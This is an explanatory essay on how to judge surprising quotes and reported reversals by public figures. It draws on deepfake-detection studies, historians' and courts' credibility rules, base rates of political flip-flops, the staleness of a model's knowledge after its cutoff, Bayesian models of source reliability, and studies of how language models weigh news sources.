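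People misattribute political wisdom to Thomas Jefferson in the same way. Pierre Lemieux (Econlib, 2024) checked two quotes from a web page celebrating Jefferson's life and thought, and found that one was a paraphrase and the other was fake. He blames the faulty reasoning that, because a statement is true and Jefferson made only true statements, Jefferson must have said it. Twain's admirers make a similar mistake when they credit him with a joke because it is funny.

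People attach a stray saying to someone it suits, so most misattributed sayings sound like their supposed authors. Checking whether a quote sounds like the person is therefore a poor way to catch misattributions. A dull sentence about a plumber's bill would be more likely to be Twain's own than a witty saying, because nobody would have a reason to credit him with it falsely.

Lemieux recommends assuming that a quote is spurious if it has no credible source. This works well for Jefferson, whose letters scholars have collected and published. It is too harsh for something a senator may have said last night, since the recording might not be online yet. An assistant should call such a quote unsourced instead. Lemieux also notes that some quotes are historically impossible, such as Cicero's supposed remarks about the government deficit, which could not have existed in the Roman Republic. This is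 much stronger evidence of a fake than an opinion that seems unlike the speaker.

### How people judge invented speeches

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. In the first, 501 Americans judged 32 short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them invented, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. People who read only a transcript were right 57% of the time, while those who watched the video with sound were right 86% of the time. The researchers also put the test online, where 41,313 volunteers were right 43% of the time on transcripts, worse than guessing, and 83% of the time on video with sound.

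A politician's known views may still be a useful guide in ordinary life, despite the poor results on transcripts. The researchers balanced the set between speeches that matched the politician's views and speeches that clashed with them. If that balance held among both the real and the invented speeches, a reader who judged only by whether a speech matched those views would be right about half the time. In ordinary life, this method is more or less accurate than that, depending on what forgers choose to invent.

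The advantage of video is also less secure than it looks. In a later experiment in 2023, accuracy fell to 72% on fake videos that used a computer-generated voice instead of a voice actor. Convincing fakes have become easier to make since then.

That experiment used 60 clips of politicians. The real clip that people most often called fake was from 2012 and showed Barack Obama, unaware that his microphone was on, telling the Russian president Dmitry Medvedev that he would have more flexibility after his election. The remark delighted Obama's opponents. The fake that people most often believed had Trump talking about his phenomenal respect for women. Surprise was a poor guide to whether these clips were real, but they are only two clips, and surprise was sometimes a good guide. In one of the two fakes that viewers caught most often, at 97%, Trump announced the eradication of AIDS.

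Surprise can also change how people see the evidence. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) made three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the US House of Representatives. In one she said that the two parties should come closer together, much as she had in real life. In the others she attacked her own party or praised her opponents. The researchers asked viewers for their thoughts about the video without mentioning fakes. Those who distrusted the plausible version mostly thought that Pelosi was insincere, whereas those who saw the implausible versions also doubted the footage. All three used the same footage and viewers rated them as similar in quality, so the doubts about the footage probably came from the words.

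An earlier experiment with 829 people, *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* (2024), supports the same conclusion. It used a deepfake of a politician giving a radical right-wing populist speech. Participants struggled to tell the deepfake from a related authentic video, and they were more likely to doubt it because the speech was far from reality than because of technical glitches. An assistant might find a quote unlikely, then notice something odd about the lip movements, and wrongly treat these as two independent reasons for doubt. It would be safer to assess the recording before considering whether the words fit the speaker, particularly since politicians sometimes dismiss real recordings as fake.

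### Why historians and courts trust awkward statements

Historians and lawyers have long had rules for treating some awkward statements as more credible than convenient ones. Each rule relies on the idea that a certain kind of falsehood is rare because nobody has a reason to make it up.

Biblical scholars use the criterion of embarrassment, which holds that a report is more likely to be true if it would have embarrassed the people who passed it on. Their standard example is the crucifixion of Jesus. His early followers are unlikely to have invented it, because crucifixion was the most shameful form of execution in the Roman world. In Bayesian terms, the embarrassment raises the likelihood ratio by making a false report less probable.

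The main objection is that a modern reader has to guess what embarrassed the author. In one early Christian story, the child Jesus strikes a playmate dead and then revives him. Many Christians today would find this embarrassing, but whoever wrote it evidently did not. An author may also include an awkward episode on purpose. The gospels say that the apostle Peter denied knowing Jesus, which looks embarrassing for the early church, but somebody could have invented it to warn believers.

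The criterion of embarrassment depends on whether a claim embarrasses the person reporting it, but when the claim is about a politician, it is easy to consider the politician's embarrassment instead. A call for new reactors would embarrass the senator, but that is no reason to believe an opponent who reports it, because the opponent would enjoy the embarrassment. A report from the senator's own allies is much stronger evidence, because they would rather it weren't true.

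Scholars who compare old manuscripts have a related rule, the preference for the harder reading. When two copies of a text differ, they tend to favour the stranger version, because copyists are more likely to smooth out a difficulty than to create one. For example, some manuscripts of Mark's gospel attribute a quotation to "Isaiah the prophet", although part of it comes from Malachi, while others attribute it to "the prophets", which is correct. Most editors print "Isaiah", since a copyist might well have corrected the mistake but is unlikely to have introduced it.

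Quotes change in a similar way when people repeat them. If one version of the senator's remark is clumsy and another is crisp, the clumsy one is often closer to what the senator said. But accidents also produce strange readings. A tired copyist can write nonsense, which is why the classicist Martin West warned editors not to confuse a more difficult reading with a more unlikely one. Automatic captions can produce nonsense too. The rule also assumes there was an original. It can help an assistant choose between two versions of a remark, but it gives no reason to think the senator made the remark at all.

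American courts apply a third rule when they decide which second-hand statements a jury may hear. They generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for statements against interest when the speaker is unavailable to testify. These are statements so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if convinced they were true. New Jersey judges have called such statements "inherently trustworthy and reliable" in their rulings, according to a report from the New Jersey Courts.

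People sometimes make false statements against their own interest, for example to protect a relative. The more serious objection is that the rule is meant for judging whether a statement is true once we know the person made it, whereas somebody who sees a surprising quote usually wants to know whether the person said it at all. Zuckerberg never made the admission in the deepfake, so it would be absurd to argue that the words must be real because nobody would falsely admit such a thing.

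Courts face this problem too, because a defendant's friend could easily invent a confession by somebody who isn't there to deny it. In criminal cases, the federal rule therefore requires that a statement exposing its speaker to criminal liability be supported by corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy. An assistant has good reason to ask for the same support when a quote has a public figure confessing to something.

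### Two quotes from the senator

Some illustrative numbers show how an out-of-character quote can be more credible than one that sounds exactly like the speaker. Suppose that a fan page posts a picture of the senator with a line about reactors leaving a bill for our grandchildren. The line fits the senator's record, so the prior is 1 in 5. A page like this would post the line 30% of the time if the senator had said it and 10% of the time if not, because fans make up or borrow lines that suit their hero. The likelihood ratio is 3:

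1/4 × 3 = 3/4, which is a probability of about 43%

The call for new reactors has a prior of only 1 in 200. But suppose that the report comes from the newsletter of an anti-nuclear group that has supported the senator for years, and that the group writes about it with dismay. It would report such a speech 60% of the time if the senator had given it, and only once in 2,000 cases if not, since the group has no wish to invent a defeat for its own cause. The likelihood ratio is 1,200:

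1/199 × 1,200 = 1,200/199, which is a probability of about 86%

The out-of-character quote is twice as credible as the in-character one, although its prior is 40 times lower. Most of the credit belongs to the source. The ordering can easily flip back, as two more cases show:

| Quote | Who reports it | Prior | Chance of the report if true | Chance of the report if false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
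|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In character | Fan page | 1 in 5 | 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% |
| Out of character | Anti-nuclear newsletter | 1 in 200 | 60% | 0.05% | 1,200 | 86% |
| Out of character | Opponent's campaign page | 1 in 200 | 80% | 4% | 20 | 9% |
| In character | Anti-nuclear newsletter | 1 in 5 | 60% | 1% | 60 | 94% |

An opponent's page would readily publish the call for reactors whether or not it was real, so its report leaves the probability that the quote is real at 9%. If the newsletter carries both quotes, the in-character one is again more likely to be real, at 94%, even though the newsletter is 20 times more likely to print a false line that suits its cause than one that hurts it.

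With these priors, the in-character quote starts with odds about 50 times better than the other's. The out-of-character quote is therefore more credible only if its likelihood ratio is more than 50 times as large:

ratio (out of character) ÷ ratio (in character) > (1/4) ÷ (1/199) ≈ 50

The call for reactors needs a ratio of about 150, compared with the fan page's ratio of 3. The newsletter's report is well above 150, but it would fall below that if the group printed such a story falsely in more than about 1 in 250 cases, for instance because it copied quotes from social media without checking them.

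## How often do public figures change position or act unlike themselves?

Politicians' overall voting records change little from year to year. Most politicians occasionally reverse themselves on a single issue, however, so there are many reversals across hundreds of politicians and dozens of issues. A person's behaviour on a particular occasion is even harder to predict. To set a realistic prior for a claim about the anti-nuclear senator, an assistant needs separate base rates for changes in overall voting record, reversals on a single issue, and uncharacteristic behaviour on one occasion.

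### Voting records and party switches

Political scientists often summarise a legislator's votes as a single position on a scale from liberal to conservative. Keith Poole, who helped develop the standard method, concluded in 2007 that members of the US Congress adopt a position on this scale once elected and then keep it. Congress as a whole moved mostly because new members replaced old ones. *Consistency versus Responsiveness*, a study of how House members weighed the risks of changing position between 2007 and 2010, cites Poole among several researchers who found that individual members rarely reverse themselves.

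Some later analyses found more movement, including Republicans growing more conservative the longer they served. But a claim that a conservative has become more conservative will seldom seem out of character.

Politicians have good reason to keep their positions, since voters tend to see candidates who change them as less honest and less competent. The political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling began studying the subject because of the 2004 presidential election, when opponents accused John Kerry of flip-flopping over the invasion of Iraq. The Stanford Review, reporting on a draft of their research, inferred that candidates would be reluctant to switch quickly to a position that had suddenly become popular. But keeping an old position can also hurt a politician if public opinion has moved, and voters who overwhelmingly favour the new position may hardly punish a politician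 for adopting it. A reversal is therefore more likely when the politician's own voters have already changed their minds.

Changing party is the most drastic reversal. *Out of Step, Out of Party* (Shor, 2026) identified 528 state legislators who did so between 1974 and 2024. In a given year, about 0.44% of Democratic legislators and 0.16% of Republican ones switched. Their earlier votes were often a warning sign. The typical Democrat who became a Republican was already more conservative than about 91% of Democratic colleagues in the same chamber.

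Politicians who switched between the two main parties also voted very differently afterwards, shifting by an average of 0.6 on a scale where the parties' midpoints are typically 1.5 apart. An assistant that has confirmed a change of party should therefore expect several of the person's old positions to have changed.

### How a steady record can contain reversals

A voting score summarises hundreds of votes, so one change of position barely moves it. If a senator has firm positions on 50 issues, and each has a 2% chance of reversing in a given year, the senator would reverse one position a year on average. The 2% is illustrative. To measure the real rate, researchers would have to follow a fixed list of positions for years, whether or not those positions made news. Party switching is too drastic to use as a measure of how often politicians change position on single issues.

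With these numbers, about 49 of the 50 positions will be the same a year later, and a political scientist would rightly call the senator consistent. But if each position changes independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them reverses during the year is:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

The senator is therefore unlikely to have reversed on nuclear power in particular, but has quite likely reversed on something. An assistant that concludes the report must be false because the senator is consistent is using a fact about the whole record to settle one issue.

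Barack Obama's record is similarly mixed. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, uses its Flip-O-Meter to rate politicians accused of changing position as No Flip, Half Flip or Full Flop. Its *Latest Full Flop Fact-checks on Barack Obama* lists at least five Full Flops, on subjects that include same-sex marriage, the federal debt limit and fundraising by super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections). But its *Latest No Flip Fact-checks* includes No Flip ratings for him on oil drilling and on a timetable for leaving Iraq.

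A surprising vote may not be a change of position. Fowler and Lewis (2026) point out in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* that members of the majority party sometimes vote against bills that they prefer to the existing law. An anti-nuclear senator, for example, might vote against a bill to close old reactors because it would let them run for another ten years first. A headline saying that the senator had voted against closing reactors would be accurate, but a reader who concluded that the senator now supported nuclear power would be wrong.

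### What observers knew the day before

On 9 May 2012, Obama told ABC News that he thought same-sex couples should be able to get married. *President Barack Obama's shifting stance on gay marriage* (Bowers, 2012) collects his earlier statements, including that he was not a supporter of gay marriage, in 2004, and that marriage was between a man and a woman, in 2008. Someone who knew only those statements would have had good reason to doubt ABC's report.

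Someone who had followed Obama's more recent statements would have been less surprised. In October 2010 he told a group of bloggers that attitudes evolve, "including mine", although he wasn't ready to change his position. Four months later he instructed the Justice Department to stop defending the federal law against same-sex marriage, according to Time's *See Obama's 20-Year Evolution on LGBT Rights*. Joe Biden, then vice president, announced his support shortly before Obama did. On 8 May 2012, a well-informed observer would have known that Obama had not endorsed same-sex marriage as president, but would also have thought that he might do so soon.

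The reversal also returned Obama to an older position. When he ran for the Illinois Senate in 1996, he wrote on a newspaper's questionnaire that he favoured legalising same-sex marriages. By 2008 that quote sounded unlike him. HuffPost (2012) reported that when the White House communications director, Dan Pfeiffer, was asked about the questionnaire in June 2011, he said someone else had filled it out. A spokesman later said Pfeiffer had been referring to a different questionnaire. For a time, an assistant could have cited both Obama's record and his own staff as grounds for calling a real quote false.

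President Trump's reversal on regime change is more recent. Sherman (2026), in *Trump criticized regime change as ‘reckless’ policy for years*, traced his opposition back to the 2016 campaign. In May 2019 he said of Iran, "We're not looking for regime change." He raised the idea on social media in June 2025, after American strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites, but told a reporter a couple of days later that he did not want regime change because it would bring chaos. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Trump called on Iranians to take over their government.

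On 27 February, somebody relying on Trump's ten-year record would have thought such an appeal very unlikely. The latest evidence was mixed: two weeks earlier, Trump had told a reporter that regime change in Iran seemed like "the best thing that could happen", and American forces had recently captured Venezuela's president. But Tandon (2026) noted in *In Iran attack, Trump seeks what he foreswore -- regime change* that for weeks before the attack, Trump had publicly suggested a more limited goal.

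Even afterwards, an assistant could have confirmed Trump's appeal with near certainty, because the video was public, and still been unsure how far the administration's aims had changed. Two days after the appeal, his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that this was not a "so-called regime change war". Sherman rated the change a Full Flop but noted that Trump's own remarks had been inconsistent.

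Scientists also change their positions. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, had long thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. In May 2023 he told The New York Times that he no longer thought so, and that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Someone who knew only his career would probably have expected him to defend the technology. An earlier sign had come in March, though, when he told CBS News it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity.

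In all three cases, the person's recent statements were a better guide than the long record. Other people's behaviour can also help. PolitiFact found that Hillary Clinton's position on same-sex marriage changed as public opinion did, and that many other Democrats changed theirs too. If half of the anti-nuclear senator's allies have recently endorsed new reactors, the prior that the senator has done so should be well above the average for all politicians.

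Some reversals happen with little warning. Newt Gingrich, a Republican then considering a run for president, said on 7 March 2011 that Obama should establish a no-fly zone over Libya. After Obama did, Gingrich said it was the wrong thing to do. Adair (2011), in *Flip-O-Meter bounces back to life*, reported that both men received Full Flop ratings over Libya after a winter with few significant reversals. A single event can prompt several reversals at once, so an assistant should be more willing to believe claims of a reversal just after a war or crisis begins.

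### How well does character predict a single act?

Claims about conduct need a different base rate. Suppose a newspaper reports that a famously mild minister lost their temper with a waiter. Psychologists have argued for decades about how well a person's character predicts a single act like this.

A study from the 1920s tested the honesty of 8,000 schoolchildren. Children who readily cheated to inflate their marks on a written test did not reliably cheat on a puzzle. *‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’*, a legal article on how judges decide what a minimally conscious patient would have wanted, uses this result to question judges' reliance on stories about the patient's character.

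The psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed this and other studies in 1968. He found that the correlation between people's behaviour in one situation and in another was never higher than about 0.3 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. To see how weak that is, imagine a group of people who all attend a party and then a seminar. If talkativeness follows a bell curve in both places and the correlation between them is r, someone from the more talkative half at the party has this chance of being in the more talkative half at the seminar:

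1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.3 gives 60% and a correlation of 0.4 gives 63%, while guessing would give 50%.

Mischel's critics replied that researchers had measured too few acts. Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that each person's behaviour varies around an average, that this average differs between people, and that measuring behaviour on many occasions reveals it. Others put the effects of situations in famous experiments on the same scale as the effects of traits, and found that the situations' effects were no larger.

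In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), William Fleeson argued that both sides of the debate were right, based largely on research he had published in 2001. In studies of this kind, participants carry a handheld device for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day, from 1 to 7 on each of five traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Fleeson found that a typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other. It varied about as much as their emotions did.

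Fleeson found that people's averages were very stable, with correlations between one week and another typically around 0.9. By the same formula, someone in the more extraverted half of the group one week has about an 86% chance of being in that half in another week. Knowing someone's character is therefore very useful for predicting how they will behave over a month, but much less useful for predicting what they will do on a single occasion.

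Later work supports the finding of wide variation. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026) cites estimates that 18% to 33% of the variation in momentary behaviour on these traits lies between people, and the rest within each person. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher in which the typical person regularly showed most levels of most traits. However, a person's general level of a trait also predicted their behaviour at random moments well, so character is still of some use in predicting single acts.

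These studies measured everyday behaviour, such as how talkative somebody was in the past half hour. A politician's position on nuclear power should be far more stable than their mood, because it is a considered commitment and opponents will complain if it changes. An assistant should generally find it easier to believe that a calm minister was rude once than that the minister has abandoned a lifelong cause. But wide variation in ordinary behaviour does not make extreme acts common. A report that the minister had stabbed someone would still have a very low prior probability, because hardly anyone does that, whatever their character.

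Elsewhere in the *Enquiry*, the book that contains *Of Miracles*, Hume argued that odd behaviour should not surprise people too much, because it often has an ordinary cause that someone who knew all the circumstances could identify. His example is an obliging person who gives a peevish answer because he has a toothache or has not eaten. An assistant will almost never know such details, so if it cannot think of a reason why a minister would shout at a waiter, that is only weak evidence that the minister did not.

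American courts are also wary of inferring what a person did from their character. Under Rule 404 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, lawyers generally cannot use someone's character to prove that they acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. The committee that drafted the rules explained that such evidence is of slight value and may be very prejudicial. Exceptions include letting criminal defendants offer evidence of their own good character and letting lawyers use a person's earlier acts to show something else, such as a motive.

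Courts admit evidence of habit, meaning a person's regular response to a specific situation, more readily than evidence of character, and Rule 406 allows it. The distinction also helps in judging a claim about the senator. Twenty years of votes against reactor funding resemble a habit and deserve real weight when someone reports that the senator voted for it. A general impression that the senator is principled and would never change sides is closer to character evidence and deserves much less. An assistant isn't bound by the rules of evidence, so it can let both affect its prior.

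### Time since the cutoff

The chance that a position has changed grows with the time since the model's knowledge cutoff. Suppose that a model remembers 50 positions for each of the 100 US senators, or 5,000 in all, and that every one was correct at the cutoff. If each has a 2% chance of reversing in a year, the chance that a given position has reversed after t years is:

1 − 0.98^t

The table applies this to all 5,000 positions. Its last column is for the earlier example of an anonymous web page that quotes the senator calling for new reactors, with the same likelihood ratio of 30.

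| Time since the cutoff | Chance that a position has reversed | Real reversals among 5,000 positions | Chance that the anonymous report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5% | 25 | 13% |
| 1 year | 2% | 100 | 38% |
| 18 months | 3% | about 150 | 48% |
| 3 years | 5.9% | 294 | 65% |

The earlier prior of 1 in 200 is about right for a model three months past its cutoff. After 18 months the prior is 3%, and the same report from the same page is nearly as likely to be true as false:

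3/97 × 30 = 90/97, which is a probability of about 48%

Nothing about the senator or the page has changed between the two calculations. The model's information is simply older. (The calculation assumes that a senator who had changed sides would have said so in public. The prior for any exact sentence would be lower.)

An assistant that judged purely by consistency would reject all 150 or so real reversals. This failure would be easy to miss in a test that covered every position, because the assistant would be right about the other 4,850 and score 97%.

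The yearly rate is an average, and the risk probably varies widely between issues. If 500 of the 5,000 positions concern an issue on which the senators' party is changing its view, and each of those has a 16% chance of reversing in a year, they would produce 80 of the 100 reversals expected that year. The other 4,500 would produce only 20, a rate of about 0.4%. An assistant that knows positions on an issue were already changing at its cutoff should use a much higher prior for a reversal on it, and a lower one for issues that nobody was reconsidering.

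### News selects for surprise

Newspapers report when a politician changes position but rarely when one doesn't, so anyone who estimates the rate of reversals from the news will set it too high. PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter has the same problem because its ratings begin with an accusation. Its list of No Flip rulings has 28 entries, the latest from April 2021, whereas its *Latest Half Flip Fact-checks* continues to May 2025. Plenty of politicians have surely kept their positions since April 2021, but few people accuse a politician of changing when there is no sign of it. The share of rulings that are Full Flops is therefore a fair guide to how often such accusations are right, but a very poor guide to how often politicians change position.

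Selection also affects the questions an assistant receives, because users ask when they have seen a surprising report, not about the 5,000 positions at random. Suppose that over the 18 months they ask about 120 of the 150 real reversals and about 80 false ones circulating online. Then 60% of the questions concern a real reversal, although only 3% of the positions have changed. The assistant that judged purely by consistency would be right on 97% of all the positions but only 40% of the questions.

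The 60% already reflects that somebody reported a reversal, so an assistant should not use it as a prior for that same report.

### A record of old statements lags behind the person

An assistant can also go wrong by treating everything a person has ever said as equally good evidence of what they think today. In *L(u)PIN*, Kato, Purnomo and colleagues (2024) used language models to estimate the positions of 464 members of Japan's lower house on defence and nuclear power. Their method converts the opinions in each member's speeches into lists of numbers, averages them, and places the average on a line between two opposing views. The results broadly matched experts' estimates of where the parties stood, but the researchers acknowledge that if a politician suddenly changes stance, the old speeches will skew the estimate.

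The lag can be very long. Suppose that the anti-nuclear senator has given ten speeches a year against reactors for 20 years, and that each scores −1. The senator then changes sides and gives ten speeches a year in favour, each scoring +1. After 18 months there are 200 old speeches and 15 new ones:

(−200 + 15) / 215 ≈ −0.86

The average still places the senator firmly among opponents of nuclear power, and bringing it to zero would take 20 years of new speeches.

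Language models learn most strongly what many documents repeat, so a reversal may have little effect on the model even if it happened before the training cutoff. The record can also make a person look more rigid than they were, because people tend to repeat the firmest statements and forget the qualifications. In his 2006 memoir, Obama wrote that he had to remain open to the possibility that his unwillingness to support gay marriage was misguided. A summary that mentioned only his opposition would have omitted the best early sign that he might change.

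Kato and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent speeches. One way is to halve a speech's weight for every year of its age. If the senator's old record is long and the speeches come at a steady rate, the weighted average t years after the change is approximately:

1 − 2 × 0.5^t

It reaches zero after one year and about +0.3 after 18 months, so it would put the senator on the correct side. But a recent fabrication gains weight along with the recent speeches, so an assistant needs good evidence that a new statement is real before letting it outweigh twenty years of old ones.

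## How much should the source count, and do models weigh it well?

The calculations so far have treated each source's error rate as known, but in practice an assistant often has to judge a source and its claim together. Suppose an unfamiliar news site reports that the anti-nuclear senator has called for new reactors. If the site is careful, its report is strong evidence. But such a surprising report is also a reason to question whether the site is careful.

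The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann described the standard way to handle both questions in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their account, a source is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source makes the report if the claim is true and never makes it if the claim is false. An unreliable source makes the report with the same probability either way. The calculation needs three numbers:

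- *h*, the prior probability of the claim
- *r*, the trust in the source, meaning the probability that it is reliable
- *a*, the probability that an unreliable source would make this particular report

### One report changes two probabilities

If the claim is true, the report can come from a reliable source or from an unreliable one that happens to make it. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source can make the report:

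P(report | true) = r + (1 − r) × a

P(report | false) = (1 − r) × a

likelihood ratio = 1 + r / [(1 − r) × a]

Take the senator's prior of 0.5%, and suppose that trust in the site is 80% and that an unreliable site would run this story 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.802 divided by 0.002, or 401:

1/199 × 401 = 401/199, which is a probability of about 67%

The same report changes the trust in the site. A reliable site makes the report only if the claim is true, so the probability of a report from a reliable site is r × h. The probability of a report from an unreliable one is (1 − r) × a. Trust after the report is therefore:

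r × h / [r × h + (1 − r) × a] = 0.004 / 0.006, or about 67%

Counting cases shows why the two answers nearly match. In 100,000 cases like this one, reliable sites report the claim 400 times, and it is true every time. Unreliable sites report it 200 times, and it is true in one of them. Of the 600 reports, 400 come from reliable sites and 401 are true. The report therefore raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.5% to 67% and lowers the probability that the site is reliable from 80% to 67%.

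The change in trust is simpler in odds:

odds that the source is reliable, after the report = r / (1 − r) × h / a

Trust in a source falls when an unreliable source would be more likely to make the report than the claim is to be true, and rises when it would be less likely. A surprising claim can therefore raise trust in its source, as these variations show. All start from 80% trust.

| Report | Prior | Chance that an unreliable site would make it | Trust afterwards | Belief afterwards |
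|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senator calls for reactors | 0.5% | 1% | 67% | 67% |
| The same, but few people would think of inventing it | 0.5% | 0.1% | 95% | 95% |
| The same, 18 months after the model's cutoff | 3% | 1% | 92% | 93% |
| The senator attacks reactors again | 20% | 10% | 89% | 91% |

The second row has the same logic as Laplace's lottery, where few of the possible errors land on any one ticket.

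The account favors reliable sources because it assumes they cover everything, which real outlets don't. If a reliable site reported only 60% of such speeches, both figures in the first row would be about 55%.

### A second source, or a second copy?

Now suppose that another site, with the same trust and the same value of *a*, also reports the senator's call. The two are independent if, once the truth of the claim and the reliability of each site are fixed, one site's report makes the other's no more likely. Their likelihood ratios then multiply:

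1/199 × 401 × 401 ≈ 808, which is a probability of about 99.9%

Trust in the first site also recovers, to about 99.6%. Two unreliable sites would rarely make the same unlikely report by chance, so their agreement is strong evidence that both are reliable.

If the second site copied the first, it would carry the story whether or not the senator had said the words. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so belief stays at 67% and so does trust in the first site, even if there are twenty such copies.

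An assistant often can't tell whether a site did its own reporting. In the next table, the second site either copied without checking or worked independently.

| Chance that the second site copied the first | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 100% | 67% |

Even a 10% chance that one site copied the other raises the probability that the claim is false from about 0.1% to 6%. Different logos and wording are weak evidence of independence, because a writer can rephrase a story without checking it. The evidence would be stronger if one site quoted a passage of the speech that the other left out, or had its own photograph of the hall.

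### Should a surprising report lower trust in its source?

People seem to respond to unlikely reports roughly as Bovens and Hartmann say they should. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their belief in a claim and their trust in its sources when those sources are independent or share a background. The results supported Bovens and Hartmann's account, including the prediction that an unlikely report should at first reduce trust in its source somewhat.

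The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a rival model in 2011. It places reliability on a scale from always wrong to always right, and it also lowers trust in a source that reports something the listener finds unlikely. If trust falls far enough, the listener treats the source as wrong more often than right, and its reports become evidence against whatever they claim. That cannot happen in Bovens and Hartmann's model, where an unreliable source is uninformative. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compared the two models in simulations in *Formal models of source reliability*. They found surprising similarities and important differences, and concluded that important questions about how people should update their beliefs remain unresolved.

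A listener who judges a source by an existing belief may misjudge it, because the belief may be wrong. Suppose the unfamiliar site makes three reports like the one about the senator, each about a different politician, and nobody checks them. With the same numbers as before, each report halves the odds that the site is reliable, so trust in the site falls from 80% to 67%, then 50%, then 33%. Belief in the original report about the senator also falls, to about 34%. If all three politicians really had changed sides, the assistant would distrust a site that had been right every time.

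The alternative is to wait and see whether the reports prove true. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, gives the example of a pregnancy test, whose predictions people can later check against what happened. In Bovens and Hartmann's account, one confirmed report about the senator would raise trust in the site from 80% to above 99%. One confirmed error would reduce it to zero, because in that account reliable sources never make mistakes. That is too harsh for a real newspaper, which is a good reason to treat reliability as a matter of degree.

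But the outcome may come too late or never. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to compare learning from outcomes with learning from expectations. They showed that misjudging evidence quality is harmful, although people can sometimes still reach accurate beliefs. They also identified conditions in which no strategy helps.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, defend trusting a source less when its message is surprising. In their example, someone who receives a text asking for money may worry about the sender if it comes from a family member, but may suspect a scam if it comes from an acquaintance, because acquaintances rarely ask.

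Ordinary Bayesian updating with complete trust cannot explain the difference. Suppose a family member would ask for help 20% of the time when in need and 2% of the time otherwise, and an acquaintance would ask a hundredth as often in each case. Both messages have a likelihood ratio of 10. If each sender beforehand had a 10% chance of being in need, either message should raise that to about 53%.

Noor and Yang add the possibility that the message did not come from the stated source. Instead of the probabilities that the source is supposed to follow, the recipient uses a mixture:

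trust × (probability under the stated source) + (1 − trust) × (probability under the alternative)

Suppose one message in a thousand comes from a scammer, who always asks for money. The chance that the family member is in need is then 52%, almost as before, but the chance for the acquaintance is only 22%, because genuine requests from the acquaintance are so rare that a scam is the more likely explanation. Noor and Yang prove that someone who meets their other conditions for Bayesian updating, but lets the rarity of a message matter in this way, can be represented as a Bayesian who is unsure where the message came from.

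Bovens and Hartmann's formula has the same structure, with the unreliable source as the alternative. In both, trust rises only if the report was more likely to come from the trusted source than from the alternative. The argument therefore supports lowering trust when a false report could plausibly arise, but not merely because a report is strange.

Noor and Yang also show that limited trust produces a form of confirmation bias. Suppose two readers start with 80% trust in the site and agree that an unreliable site would run the senator story 1% of the time. The reader whose prior is 0.5% ends with 67% trust, while the other, whose prior is 20%, ends with 99%. Both followed the rule correctly, but they now disagree about the site as well as the senator.

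A reader might also reconsider the prior. Noor and Yang mention a 2012 model by Pietro Ortoleva in which sufficiently unlikely news leads people to do this. An assistant should often start here, because its record of the senator may be out of date. Raising the prior from 0.5% to 3% to allow for the 18 months since the cutoff is enough to make the report increase trust in the site instead of reducing it. An assistant should make that correction before it lowers its trust in a source, and it should not apply the lower trust to other stories until somebody has checked the report.

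Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, found signs that language models also judge a source partly by what it claims. Guan gave six models the records of two fictional villagers who forecast a river's level. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models gave a new river forecast more credence when the better forecaster endorsed it, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale.

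The better forecaster's advantage on claims about natural causes, such as what had caused a fever, was about 5 to 18 points smaller when the forecaster said a river spirit supplied the forecasts than when the forecaster said they read a marked post. The forecaster's record was the same in both cases. For two of the models, relying on an intuitive feel for the river reduced the advantage by at least about as much, so the lack of a checkable method may matter more than the spirit. Models that discount a good record because of an odd remark could make the same mistake with an outlet that reports an odd but true story.

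### Do models follow reliable sources or popular ones?

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named news site had given a certain figure, and asked it to answer again. The figure was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the true value. The 132 news sites varied in popularity and reliability, and the researchers took the reliability scores from a combination of existing ratings.

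A model that weighed sources well would change its answer more when the figure came from a reliable site. The researchers compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same distortion. The more reliable site produced the larger change in 51% or 52% of pairs, depending on the model, while chance would give 50%. The size of the change correlated slightly more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), but both correlations were small.

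Larger and newer models were better at recognising whether a figure would make their answers more accurate. GPT-5, the newest model tested but well behind current ones, kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 53%. But larger and newer models were no better at giving weight to reliable sites.

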